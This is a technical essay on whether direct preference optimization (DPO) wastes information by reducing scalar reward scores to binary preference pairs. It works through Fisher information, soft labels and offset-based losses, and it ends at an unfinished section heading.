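# Does DPO Lose Statistical Efficiency by Turning Scalar Rewards into Preference Pairs?

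## How DPO turns rewards into preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with each pair labeled to show which response is better. This preference training comes near the end of a model's training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and then to follow instructions by imitating example answers (supervised fine-tuning). It raises the probability of responses that people, or a program used in their place, judge better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) proposed DPO as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, in which developers train a separate model to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores.

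DPO is now in routine use. LLM-jp-4, a family of Japanese and English models, undergoes supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, without reinforcement learning (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). The OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 pipelines place DPO between supervised fine-tuning and a final round of reinforcement learning (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026).

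In many such projects, a judge first gives every response a numerical score, and the developers then keep only which response in each pair scored higher. This may waste data. Judging whether it does is easier after seeing where the scores come from and why DPO doesn't use them.

### Where the scores come from

A scalar reward is a number that scores one response to one prompt. Some of these scores come from people. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) lists four public datasets with human scalar feedback, including OpenAI's summarization data. It also lists one from Anthropic in which annotators ranked responses instead. Human scoring is slow and expensive, so many developers use a model as the judge. The judge may be a general chat model with a grading rubric or a reward model, which is a network trained only to score responses. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024)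 describes mostly synthetic preference data that the company's own reward model ranked.

The remaining source of rewards is automatic tests, which often give only two values. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that operates web pages while a checker marks each step PASS or FAIL. To make DPO data, the developers look for two attempts that reached the same page in the same state and then diverged, and they pair the passing action with the failing one. For example, if the goal required setting a priority field to High, they pair that action with setting it to Low. A pass/fail reward loses less in this conversion than a graded one, because the difference between a pass and a fail is always the same size and the winner always passed. The conversion still loses any state where all the attempts passed or all of them failed, because no pair exists there.

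### The derivation

DPO and RLHF share an objective. Write $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that a model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$; this assignment of probabilities is the model's policy. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before preference training, and let $r(x,y)$ be the reward. The aim is to find the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

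The first term is the average reward over prompts from the collection $\mathcal{D}$ and responses generated by the model. The second is a penalty for deviating from the reference policy. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under $\pi$ of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

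RLHF attacks this problem by trial and error: the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, note that the procedure keeps four models in memory at once, where DPO needs two. The saving is possible because the problem has an exact solution on paper. For a single prompt, writing out the KL term and collecting logarithms turns the objective into

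$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)+\beta\log Z(x),\qquad \pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Here $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ is the partition function, the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. It does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two arguments are equal. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, the reference policy with each response reweighted by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$.

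Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, and let $\beta=1$. The reweighted values are 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, which sum to $Z=2.793$. Dividing by $Z$ gives an optimal policy of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The middle response loses a little probability even though its reward is higher than the first's.

For a real language model nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since the sum runs over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

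$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Any reward function therefore has an expression in terms of its own optimal policy, apart from one unknown constant per prompt.

The next ingredient is a model of how comparisons arise. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the difference of their rewards:

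$$P(y_w\succ y_l\,|\,x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The subscripts stand for winner and loser, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Substituting the expression for the reward into this formula cancels $\beta\log Z(x)$, because both responses answer the same prompt and so share that term. In the toy case, the log ratios of the best and the middle response are 0.973 and −0.027. Their difference is 1, which equals the difference in reward and can be computed without $Z$.

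What remains is to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, and to choose the parameters that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. That gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

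The implicit reward is $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$. It is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. Each training step raises the winner's log probability and lowers the loser's, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. The update is therefore larger when the implicit reward ranks the loser above the winner, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

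Scores appear nowhere in this loss. The data enter only through which response sits in the winner's place.

The cancellation also means that a perfect learner would need only all the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, including their sizes. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt multiplies $Z(x)$ by a factor and leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged. For example, if a judge scores every answer to one question two points too high, the target policy stays the same.

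### From four scores to one label

UltraFeedback is the standard example of a scored dataset used for DPO. For each of 63,967 prompts, Cui and colleagues picked four models at random from a pool of 17 to write answers. GPT-4 then graded every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, which gave each prompt sixteen grades. It graded the four answers to a prompt together to keep its standard consistent.

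Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) turned these grades into pairs in *Zephyr*. For each prompt, they averaged the four grades of each response, kept the response with the highest mean as "chosen", and drew one of the other three at random as "rejected", which reduced sixteen grades to one label. They drew at random instead of taking the lowest-scored response because they wanted more varied pairs and a harder task for DPO. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) counts 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs in the resulting dataset, UltraFeedback Binarized.

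With this recipe, Zephyr-7B scored 7.34 out of ten on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 rates conversations. Llama2-Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta trained with RLHF, scored 6.86. Pairs like these can train a good model, but it is unclear what the grades behind them would have added.

Some of this information is lost before the pairs are made. *Helpful or Safe?* checks 500 random pairs from UltraFeedback against three other scorers. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the chosen-over-rejected order 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but a scorer built to measure safety agreed only 45.2% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The order therefore depends on a choice about how to trade one kind of quality against another, which the pair doesn't record. That choice is made when someone averages the aspects into one number, so a method that trained on the average itself would inherit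 it too.

Other developers use variations of this method. For *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a judge model scored four candidate responses per prompt, and the team ranked them by a composite of the judge's scores, response length and the language of the model's reasoning. They paired the best eligible candidate with the worst of the rest, which left 12,204 pairs for the smaller of their two models. The LLM-jp-4 team also keeps the best and worst of four, and then filters the pairs by the difference in score. The score difference therefore affects which pairs are used in training, but not how much each one counts. Rafailov and colleagues also built pairs from scores when they introduced DPO. In one experiment, on writing film reviews with positive sentiment, they scored four completions per prompt with a sentiment classifier and made all six possible pairs.

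Some preference pairs are built without scoring the responses, so they discard no reward information. For example, half of the roughly 250,000 single-turn pairs in OLMo 3's DPO stage match a response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, with one from a much smaller model in the same family. The large model's response is preferred because it is presumed to be better.

### What the label leaves out

Suppose a judge scores three pairs of responses on a ten-point scale as (9, 8), (9, 2) and (3, 2). The first response scores higher in each pair, so DPO receives the same label for all three. At the first step of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero. All three pairs then have a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69, and their updates have the same weight, $\beta/2$. The weights later differ, but only because the model's probabilities have changed, since the loss doesn't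 include the judge's scores.

Preference pairs made from the scores (9, 8) and (9, 2) look the same because they omit the reward gap, the difference between the two scores. NVIDIA's team described this problem in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*. Some of their rejected responses were only slightly worse than the chosen ones and others were much worse, but DPO pushed the two apart regardless. They blamed this for overfitting and for needlessly "unlearning" good responses, and addressed it with a loss that trains on the gap.

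How much preference labels reveal about the size of a reward gap depends on whether they come from people or from scores. When people compare two responses whose true rewards differ by 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, about a quarter of them pick the worse one. The split of votes therefore reveals the size of the gap, but estimating it takes many comparisons, and how much a single vote reveals depends on how large the gap is. When labels are computed from scores, the higher-scoring response always wins, whether the scores are 9 and 8 or 9 and 2, so repeating the comparison adds no information. Only comparisons with other responses could help, by showing how many of them score between the two.

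The reward pairs (9, 8) and (3, 2) have the same gap, but the label drops the reward level, which is how good the two responses are in absolute terms. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, point out that it makes sense to imitate both responses when both are good and to forget both when both are poor, but an algorithm given only the preference cannot distinguish these cases. The earlier result that adding a constant to every reward changes nothing still holds, because it concerns a shift in *all* the responses to a prompt, not just these two. If these two are poor compared with the other responses the model might have written, the optimal policy lowers the probability of both, including the winner. The middle response in the toy case is a mild example, since it would win a comparison with the first response and still lose probability.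 How much harm the missing information does in practice is a separate question.

The third loss comes from unused responses. Zephyr's recipe discards two of every four scored responses, and Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, call it suboptimal both for this and for discarding the reward values. They tried making more pairs from the same four responses, using UltraFeedback and a 7-billion-parameter model. Training on three pairs per prompt beat ordinary one-pair DPO in 58.1% of head-to-head comparisons, but training on all six won only 48.1%. The ranking reversed on MT-Bench, where six pairs scored 7.38, one pair 7.34 and three pairs 7.22. A handful of training runs on one model is too little to establish a trend, but the results give little reason to think that extra pairs alone recover the value of the unused responses.

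### The efficiency charge

Statistical efficiency measures how good a policy a method obtains from a given number of labelled examples. Let $J_\beta(\pi)$ be the value of the KL-penalised objective under the true reward, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under that objective. The shortfall of a trained policy $\hat\pi$ is $J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)$. The objection to DPO is that, from the same reference policy, training on pairs made from a dataset's scores leaves a larger shortfall than training on the scores themselves, or needs more examples to reach the same shortfall.

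This version of the charge holds only if the scores are worth having. Viano and colleagues claim their method learns faster than DPO when the rating gaps are accurate, but they grant that people give less noisy answers when they compare responses than when they rate them. Efficiency also depends on what is counted. As Chen and colleagues observe, scoring $K$ responses takes $K$ judgments, while comparing every pair takes $K(K-1)/2$, so four responses need four ratings or six comparisons. A developer who already has scores saves nothing by discarding them, but one who still has to pay annotators might reasonably buy comparisons.

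People often conflate this charge with the complaint that DPO does not suit its objective. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) makes the best-known version of that complaint. If one response always beats another, the Bradley-Terry model can only fit this with an infinite reward gap. The optimal policy then gives the loser zero probability however large $\beta$ is, so the KL penalty stops working. The same thing can happen with a response that truly wins only 80% of the time, if the dataset holds just a few comparisons and it wins them all. Labels computed from scores are the extreme case, since they are deterministic by construction.

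*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the two complaints by splitting DPO's error into three parts: preferences that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, a model too limited to represent the right scores, and finite data. The first part can be present even when preferences rank the responses consistently. Suppose that A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. Reward gaps add up, so the Bradley-Terry model requires A to beat C 88% of the time. If the real figure is 73%, no assignment of rewards fits all three comparisons, and neither a bigger network nor more data will change that. The efficiency complaint concerns the finite-data part. Azar and colleagues confirm that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy if the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly and noisy comparisons are unlimited, so the only remaining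 question in that case is how quickly each approaches that policy as the data grows.

Xiao and colleagues separately discuss whether a model learns better from responses it has just written than from a fixed dataset. RLHF generates new responses throughout training, while standard DPO uses a fixed dataset, but this difference doesn't depend on the form of the label. Online versions of DPO keep collecting new pairs, and a loss that uses scores can run on a fixed dataset. Comparing RLHF with standard DPO therefore gives only weak evidence about scores versus pairs, because it also changes where the responses come from. In addition, the reward model in the usual form of RLHF is trained on binary comparisons, so its scores are derived from the same kind of label that DPO uses.

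## How much one comparison reveals about the reward gap

Suppose that the true reward of one response exceeds that of another by $D$ on the Bradley-Terry scale. A developer who wants to know $D$ can ask a judge which response is better, or can ask for a measurement of the difference. Fisher information puts these two kinds of answer on a common footing. If an observation $Y$ has probability (or probability density) $f(Y;D)$, its Fisher information about $D$ is

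$$I(D)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial D}\log f(Y;D)\right)^2\right].$$

The derivative measures how much a small change in $D$ would alter the probability of what the developer observed. When it is close to zero for the outcomes that usually occur, the developer learns little about $D$ from observing them. Information from independent observations adds up, so an unbiased estimate of $D$ from $n$ of them has a variance of at least $1/(nI)$, where $I$ is the information from one observation.

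### The information in one label

Under the Bradley-Terry model the better response wins with probability $p=\sigma(D)$. The derivative of the log probability is $1-p$ if it wins and $-p$ if it loses. Squaring these and weighting them by how often each happens gives

$$I(D)=p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p).$$

The information from one comparison is largest, at 1/4, when the two responses are equally good. At a reward gap of 3, the better response wins 95% of the time and the information falls to 0.045. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares such pairs to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, whose result reveals little about either player's ability. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 16 comparisons if the gap is near zero, 89 if it is 3, and 600 if it is 5.

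The same factor affects trained reward models. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives an error bound for neural networks in which the error in a gap is the error in the predicted win probability divided by $p(1-p)$. An error of four percentage points puts the gap off by 0.16 when a model predicts 54% and the truth is 50%, but by 1.65 when it predicts 99% and the truth is 95%.

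### When a noisy score is worth more

Now suppose the developer measures the gap directly, with Gaussian noise of variance $V$. The derivative of the log density is $(Y-D)/V$, and its average square is $1/V$. A measurement and a comparison are therefore equally informative when

$$V=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}=(1+e^{-D})(1+e^{D})=e^{D}+2+e^{-D}.$$

The scores reveal more about the reward gap than a comparison does if their noise is below this level. The last column of the table applies when a judge scores each response separately with independent errors. The difference between two scores then has twice the variance of a single score.

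| Reward gap $D$ | Better response wins | Information in one label | Break-even variance $V$ | Break-even standard deviation of each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 22 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 150 | 8.7 |

Take a judge whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 on this scale. If two responses are about equally good, one comparison carries twice as much information as the judge's pair of scores. If the gap is 3, the scores carry nearly three times as much as the comparison. (This sets one comparison against two scores, so a developer who pays per judgment should shift the break-even point somewhat in favour of comparisons.)

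The table is relevant only when the comparison and the scores come from separate judgments. A label computed from a pair of scores cannot carry more information than the scores. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that this limit does not apply to all comparisons, even though a comparison yields at most one bit and a score is a real number, because people make different errors when they compare than when they score.

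They also show that, when estimating the quality of many items, the worst-case error depends in the same way on the number of items and the number of measurements under both methods. Collecting more data therefore favours neither method. Which one is better depends on the noise of each method and the range of true qualities. With comparisons, the worst-case error grows without limit as that range widens, for the reason shown in the bottom rows of the table.

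All this assumes that the judge notices whatever separates the two responses. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, drops that assumption by multiplying the gap by an attention factor $a$, so that the better response wins with probability $\sigma(aD)$. The information in a label becomes $a^2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now $\sigma(aD)$. For two responses of nearly equal quality, an annotator with half the attention therefore supplies a quarter of the information. The loss is smaller at wider gaps, because inattention also makes the outcome less predictable. At a gap of 3, halving attention reduces the information from 0.045 to 0.037. Labels also reveal only the product $aD$, no matter how many are collected. A gap of 4 examined at a quarter of full attention produces the same 73% win rate as a gap of 1 examined at full attention. For this reason, a fluent answer with a subtle error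 might look nearly tied with a correct one.

Xing also tested how well a single reward scale fits 15,001 decisive votes between 32 models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two chat models. The votes were more inconsistent than chance would explain, but the best Bradley-Terry fit lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison. These votes rank models and pool many prompts and voters, so they are indirect evidence about individual responses. Still, they suggest the Bradley-Terry model is a reasonable approximation for calculations like the ones above.

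### Keeping only the sign of a noisy score

Many developers already have a noisy measurement of the gap and keep only its sign, and this needs a separate calculation. Let the measurement be $D$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$, and write $t=D/s$. The sign is positive with probability $\Phi(t)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\phi$ is its density. The derivative of that probability with respect to $D$ is $\phi(t)/s$. For an observation with two outcomes, Fisher information is the square of this derivative divided by the product of the two probabilities. The full measurement carries $1/s^2$, so the share that survives is

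$$\frac{\phi(t)^2}{\Phi(t)\,(1-\Phi(t))}.$$

At a gap of zero, $\phi(0)^2=1/(2\pi)$ and both probabilities are one half, so the share is $2/\pi$, or 64%. At a gap of one standard deviation, the share is $0.242^2/(0.841\times0.159)$, or 44%. It falls to 13% at two standard deviations and 1.5% at three. *A Lower Bound for the Fisher Information Measure* (2013) gives an equivalent formula for an electronic signal that a device reduces to plus or minus one.

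Kipnis and Duchi (2019) proved in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* that when each Gaussian measurement is reduced to one bit, estimation can be at most 64% as efficient as with the full values. Even the best one-bit procedure therefore needs $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, times as many measurements. Reaching this limit requires a threshold near the true value, but it is enough to make a rough estimate and move the threshold there once. Preference labels have no adjustable threshold because they only record whether the gap is above zero. The nearest equivalent is to compare a response with others of about the same quality.

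Recording slightly more than the sign preserves much more information. *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Bit-Constrained Stochastic Optimization* (2026) confirms the $2/\pi$ figure by exact calculation, and also shows that the information in a single measurement levels off at its full value as the number of stored bits rises. For example, a label could have four grades, from "much better" to "much worse", with cut-offs at zero and at one standard deviation on either side. By the same method as above, it would keep 88% of the information at a gap of zero. At a gap of two standard deviations, it would keep 46%, compared with 13% for the sign.

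### Sampled labels and sign labels

Whether repeated labels can reveal a gap depends on the source of their randomness. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that each annotator adds a personal bias to the reward of each response and picks the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the label is the sign of the sum of the gap and logistic noise. Each new annotator brings new noise, so at a gap of 1 about 73 in every 100 pick the better response. The developer can estimate the gap from these proportions as $\log(73/27)$, or 0.99, which is close to the true value. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) restates a general version of this result, in which enough such labels, covering all the responses, determine the distribution proportional to $\exp(r)$.

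A label computed from two fixed scores adds no new randomness, so a small change in a positive reward gap $D$ does not change it. The label therefore has zero Fisher information about the size of the gap.

Real datasets can fit either description, depending on what the developer wants to estimate. A GPT-4 grade in UltraFeedback is a noisy measurement of a response's quality, so knowing which of two responses got the higher grade preserves some of the grades' information about quality. If the developer wants to recover the grades themselves, the comparison gives only their order.

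The two kinds of label also affect training differently. For one pair, let $h$ be the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. The DPO loss is $\log(1+e^{-h})$, which is 0.31 at $h=1$, 0.049 at $h=3$ and 0.0067 at $h=5$. It keeps falling as $h$ grows, so no finite gap minimises it. If the same pair appears 100 times and one response wins 95 of them, the 5 reversed labels penalise a large gap in its favour, and the total loss is lowest at a gap of $\log 19$, or about 2.94. With sign labels the same response wins every time, so the gap that the model ends up with depends on the learning rate, the number of training steps and the other pairs in the data. Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as one defence. They think RLHF suffers less from this problem because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits and never reaches extreme gaps.

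### What many signs reveal together

Developers rarely label the same pair many times. They rely on a model that shares its parameters across pairs, so labels on one pair inform its estimates for others. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of accuracy and brevity, and across many pairs, a response one point more accurate wins whenever it is less than three points worse on brevity, and loses otherwise. Accuracy must then have three times the weight of brevity. But the labels don't determine the size of the weights, because weights of 3 and 1 produce the same labels as weights of 30 and 10.

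One-bit compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from the signs of linear measurements, has the same limit. *Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals* (2014) explains that the signs allow an accurate estimate of the signal's direction but contain no information about its magnitude. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on One-Bit Compressed Sensing of Approximately Sparse Signals* (2026) concludes that there is "no hope" of recovering the magnitude from plain signs.

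For a linear reward, the direction of the weight vector is most of what a developer needs. It determines the ratio between any two reward gaps, leaving only the overall scale unknown. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving $\beta$, which developers tune anyway. So sign labels lose very little if rewards really are linear in features the model has learned and the pairs are varied enough.

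A more flexible reward model lacks this protection, because any increasing transformation of the rewards fits the same labels. In the earlier toy case, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the optimal policy gave the best response a probability of 0.53. Changing the rewards to 0, 1 and 5 leaves every label the same but raises that probability to 0.96. Language models presumably fall between these cases, because they share a great deal across responses but their implicit rewards need not be linear in a fixed set of features.

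Engineers can recover the scale by dithering, which means adding an offset to each measurement before taking its sign. *One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation* (2014) proves that known nonzero offsets make the magnitude recoverable. With preferences, this would mean asking whether one response beats the other by at least two points, for example. Random noise can also restore the information about scale that clean labels lack. A developer with exact scores could flip each label with probability $\sigma(-D)$, which would reproduce the labels of the Bradley-Terry model.

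Sharing parameters also changes which pairs are most useful. Shen and colleagues give the Fisher information for a linear reward, in which each pair contributes $p(1-p)$ times the outer product of the difference between its two feature vectors. Wider feature differences increase the outer product, but they also tend to make the outcome more predictable, which shrinks $p(1-p)$. Suppose the direction of the parameter vector is known and only its scale is unknown. A comparison with reward gap $D$ then gives $D^2p(1-p)$ of information about the relative size of the scale. This peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. A hundred comparisons at that gap determine the scale to within about 15%, compared with 25% at a gap of 5 and 41% at a gap of 0.5.

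This explains why Shen and colleagues recommend pairs with moderate gaps, even though a pair considered in isolation is most informative when it is nearly tied. They tested eight ways of choosing pairs for annotation on two datasets and three language models, and methods based on Fisher information performed best.

### Soft labels

A developer who has scores doesn't need to flip labels at random, because the loss can use the probability itself. A soft label is the probability $q$ that the first response beats the second, and scores supply it through the Bradley-Terry formula, $q=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$. The loss for a pair becomes

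$$-q\log\sigma(h)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-h),$$

where $h$ is now the first response's implicit reward minus the second's. Its derivative with respect to $h$ is $\sigma(h)-q$, which is zero when $h=r_1-r_2$. One soft label therefore has the same effect as an unlimited number of sampled labels on the same pair. With a binary label the derivative is $\sigma(h)-1$, which is never zero.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists several ways to get soft labels. A developer can query a model judge repeatedly and average its verdicts, ask it for a numerical preference, use the probability it assigns to each verdict, or convert a reward model's scores. Human votes can also provide soft labels, but small panels rarely measure large gaps. At a gap of 3, five voters unanimously choose the better response 78% of the time, which gives $q=1$, so the loss again has no finite minimum.

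Scores must also be in the right units. If a difference of seven points on a ten-point scale were used directly as $D$, the better response would be predicted to win 99.9% of the time, which may be far too high. The developer has to choose a conversion factor, for example by fitting it to a sample of human comparisons. An error in this factor scales every gap by the same proportion, so it does the same kind of harm as a badly chosen $\beta$.

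Recovering the gaps accurately doesn't guarantee better output. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) simulates a choice among 100 actions with a linear reward, using 500,000 training examples that cluster in two places. Training with the soft-label loss above fitted the preferences accurately, but the policy's most likely action had a low reward. Ordinary DPO put more probability on high-reward actions. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text, since a model that always picks its most likely output would pick a poor one.

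This criticism of soft labels may be too harsh. The simulated policy multiplied the training distribution by $\exp(r)$, so it is the optimal policy for $\beta=1$ when the training distribution is the reference. If that policy peaks at a low reward, the simplest remedy is a smaller $\beta$. DPO's exaggerated gaps have a similar effect, but the developer doesn't control their size.

### When large gaps need no measuring

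A good defense of binary labels is that they lose the most information about large gaps, whose direction is the easiest to learn. Xing gives a lower bound on the number of labels needed to identify the better response. For 95% reliability with full attention, the bound is 82 labels at a gap of 0.2 and 4 at a gap of 1, where a majority vote needs 11. At a gap of 3, a single label is right 95% of the time.

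If only the best response matters, knowing the order of the rewards is enough. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to pick the best of several outputs only has to rank them correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward works. Order is also enough for the KL-penalised objective as $\beta$ approaches zero, because the optimal policy then puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward.

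For larger $\beta$ the target is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, which depends on the sizes of the gaps. Consider a prompt with two possible responses, and let $\pi$ be the probability that the optimal policy gives the better one. The shortfall of a trained policy is $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. For a small error $\delta$ in the estimated gap, this is about $\pi(1-\pi)\delta^2/(2\beta)$. After $n$ sampled comparisons, with $n$ large, $\delta^2$ averages about $1/(n\,p(1-p))$, so the expected shortfall is roughly

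$$\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{2\beta n\,p(1-p)}.$$

With $\beta=1$ and equal reference probabilities, $\pi$ equals $p$ and the shortfall is $1/(2n)$ at every gap. As the gap grows, comparisons measure it less precisely, but the policy becomes less sensitive to it in exactly the same proportion. The reply therefore holds in this case, even though the target depends on $\exp(r/\beta)$.

It fails when the better response is rare under the reference policy. Suppose the better response is 100 times less likely than the other and the reward gap is 4.6, just enough to offset this. The optimal policy then gives each response 50%, which is where it is most sensitive to the gap, but one comparison carries information of only 0.0098. The expected shortfall is about 25 times larger than before. This case is plausible, because the reference probabilities of two long responses can easily differ by more than a factor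 of 100.

Sign labels instead do most of their harm at near ties. If training continues until the better response has all the probability, the shortfall is $\beta\log(1/\pi)$, where $\pi$ is that response's probability under the optimal policy. With $\beta=1$ and equal reference probabilities, the shortfall is 0.007 at a gap of 5, 0.31 at a gap of 1 and 0.64 at a gap of 0.1. This fits the NVIDIA team's complaint that DPO unlearned rejected responses that were almost as good as the chosen ones. The shortfall grows when the better response is rare under the reference policy. If it is 100 times less likely than the other response and the gap is 1, the optimal policy gives it 2.6%, but sign labels push it towards 100%, for a shortfall of 3.6.

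Won and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how to build preference pairs, with some seeking the largest possible difference in quality and others the finest distinctions. These calculations suggest that the best choice depends on where the labels come from. If a developer computes the labels from scores and trains with plain DPO, wide gaps are safer because exaggerating them does the least damage. If people supply the labels, moderate gaps provide more information about the scale of the reward.

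## Training losses that use the size of the gap

A developer who has scores can use them in the loss and still train on pairs, so the partition function still cancels. As before, let $h$ be the first response's implicit reward minus the second's, with the higher-scoring response first, and let $\Delta$ be the reward gap given by the scores. DPO pushes $h$ upward without limit. In the methods in this section, $\Delta$ determines how strongly the loss pushes $h$, and in most of them it also determines the value of $h$ at which the pushing stops.

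### Adding an offset

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, make the smallest change to DPO. They subtract an offset inside the logistic function:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{offset}}=-\log\sigma(h-\Delta_r),\qquad \Delta_r=\alpha f(s_w-s_l).$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the winner's and loser's scores, $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the offset. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives ordinary DPO. Each training step still raises the winner's log probability and lowers the loser's, but the pair's weight is now $\beta\,\sigma(\Delta_r-h)$, so a pair with a large offset keeps a high weight for longer.

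The term $\sigma(h-\Delta_r)$ in the loss is the probability, under the logistic noise of the Bradley-Terry model, that the implicit gap plus noise exceeds $\Delta_r$. The method therefore assumes that the scores set a minimum for the noisy gap, and it does not penalise larger gaps. At $h=\Delta_r$ the gradient weight is still $\beta/2$, and no finite gap minimises the loss. If the method instead treated the scores as an exact observation of the noisy gap, the likelihood would gain a second factor, $\sigma(\Delta_r-h)$, and would peak at $h=\Delta_r$.

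In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues set $\alpha=1$ and take $f$ to be the logarithm. If $d$ is the score difference, the loss simplifies to $\log(1+d\,e^{-h})$. Its weight at the first training step is $\beta d/(1+d)$, compared with $\beta/2$ for every pair in DPO. A difference of 2 gets a weight of $0.67\beta$, and a difference of 0.01 gets $0.01\beta$. This version works mostly by giving less weight to near ties, where sign labels do the most harm.

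"Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset" tested offset DPO against DPO on two tasks where a classifier supplies the scores, training many models with different values of $\beta$. The runs with the best trade-offs were those that no other run beat on both reward and KL divergence from the reference policy. When GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews, offset DPO produced all of these runs with 5,000 pairs, 66% with 7,500 and all with 10,000. When GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) learned to avoid toxic text, offset DPO produced all of them with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs and 57% with 10,000. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO hardly reduced toxicity, while offset DPO cut it by almost half.

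This is some of the most direct support for the claim that DPO loses statistical efficiency, since the advantage on toxicity was largest when pairs were scarce. However, the change between 9,000 and 10,000 pairs is so abrupt that it may be partly due to chance in training. The evidence from human scores is weaker. On summaries that people had rated from 1 to 7, offset DPO beat DPO in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. Each figure comes from 100 prompts and has a standard error of about five percentage points, so only the 62% is clearly above 50%.

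### Matching the gap with a squared error

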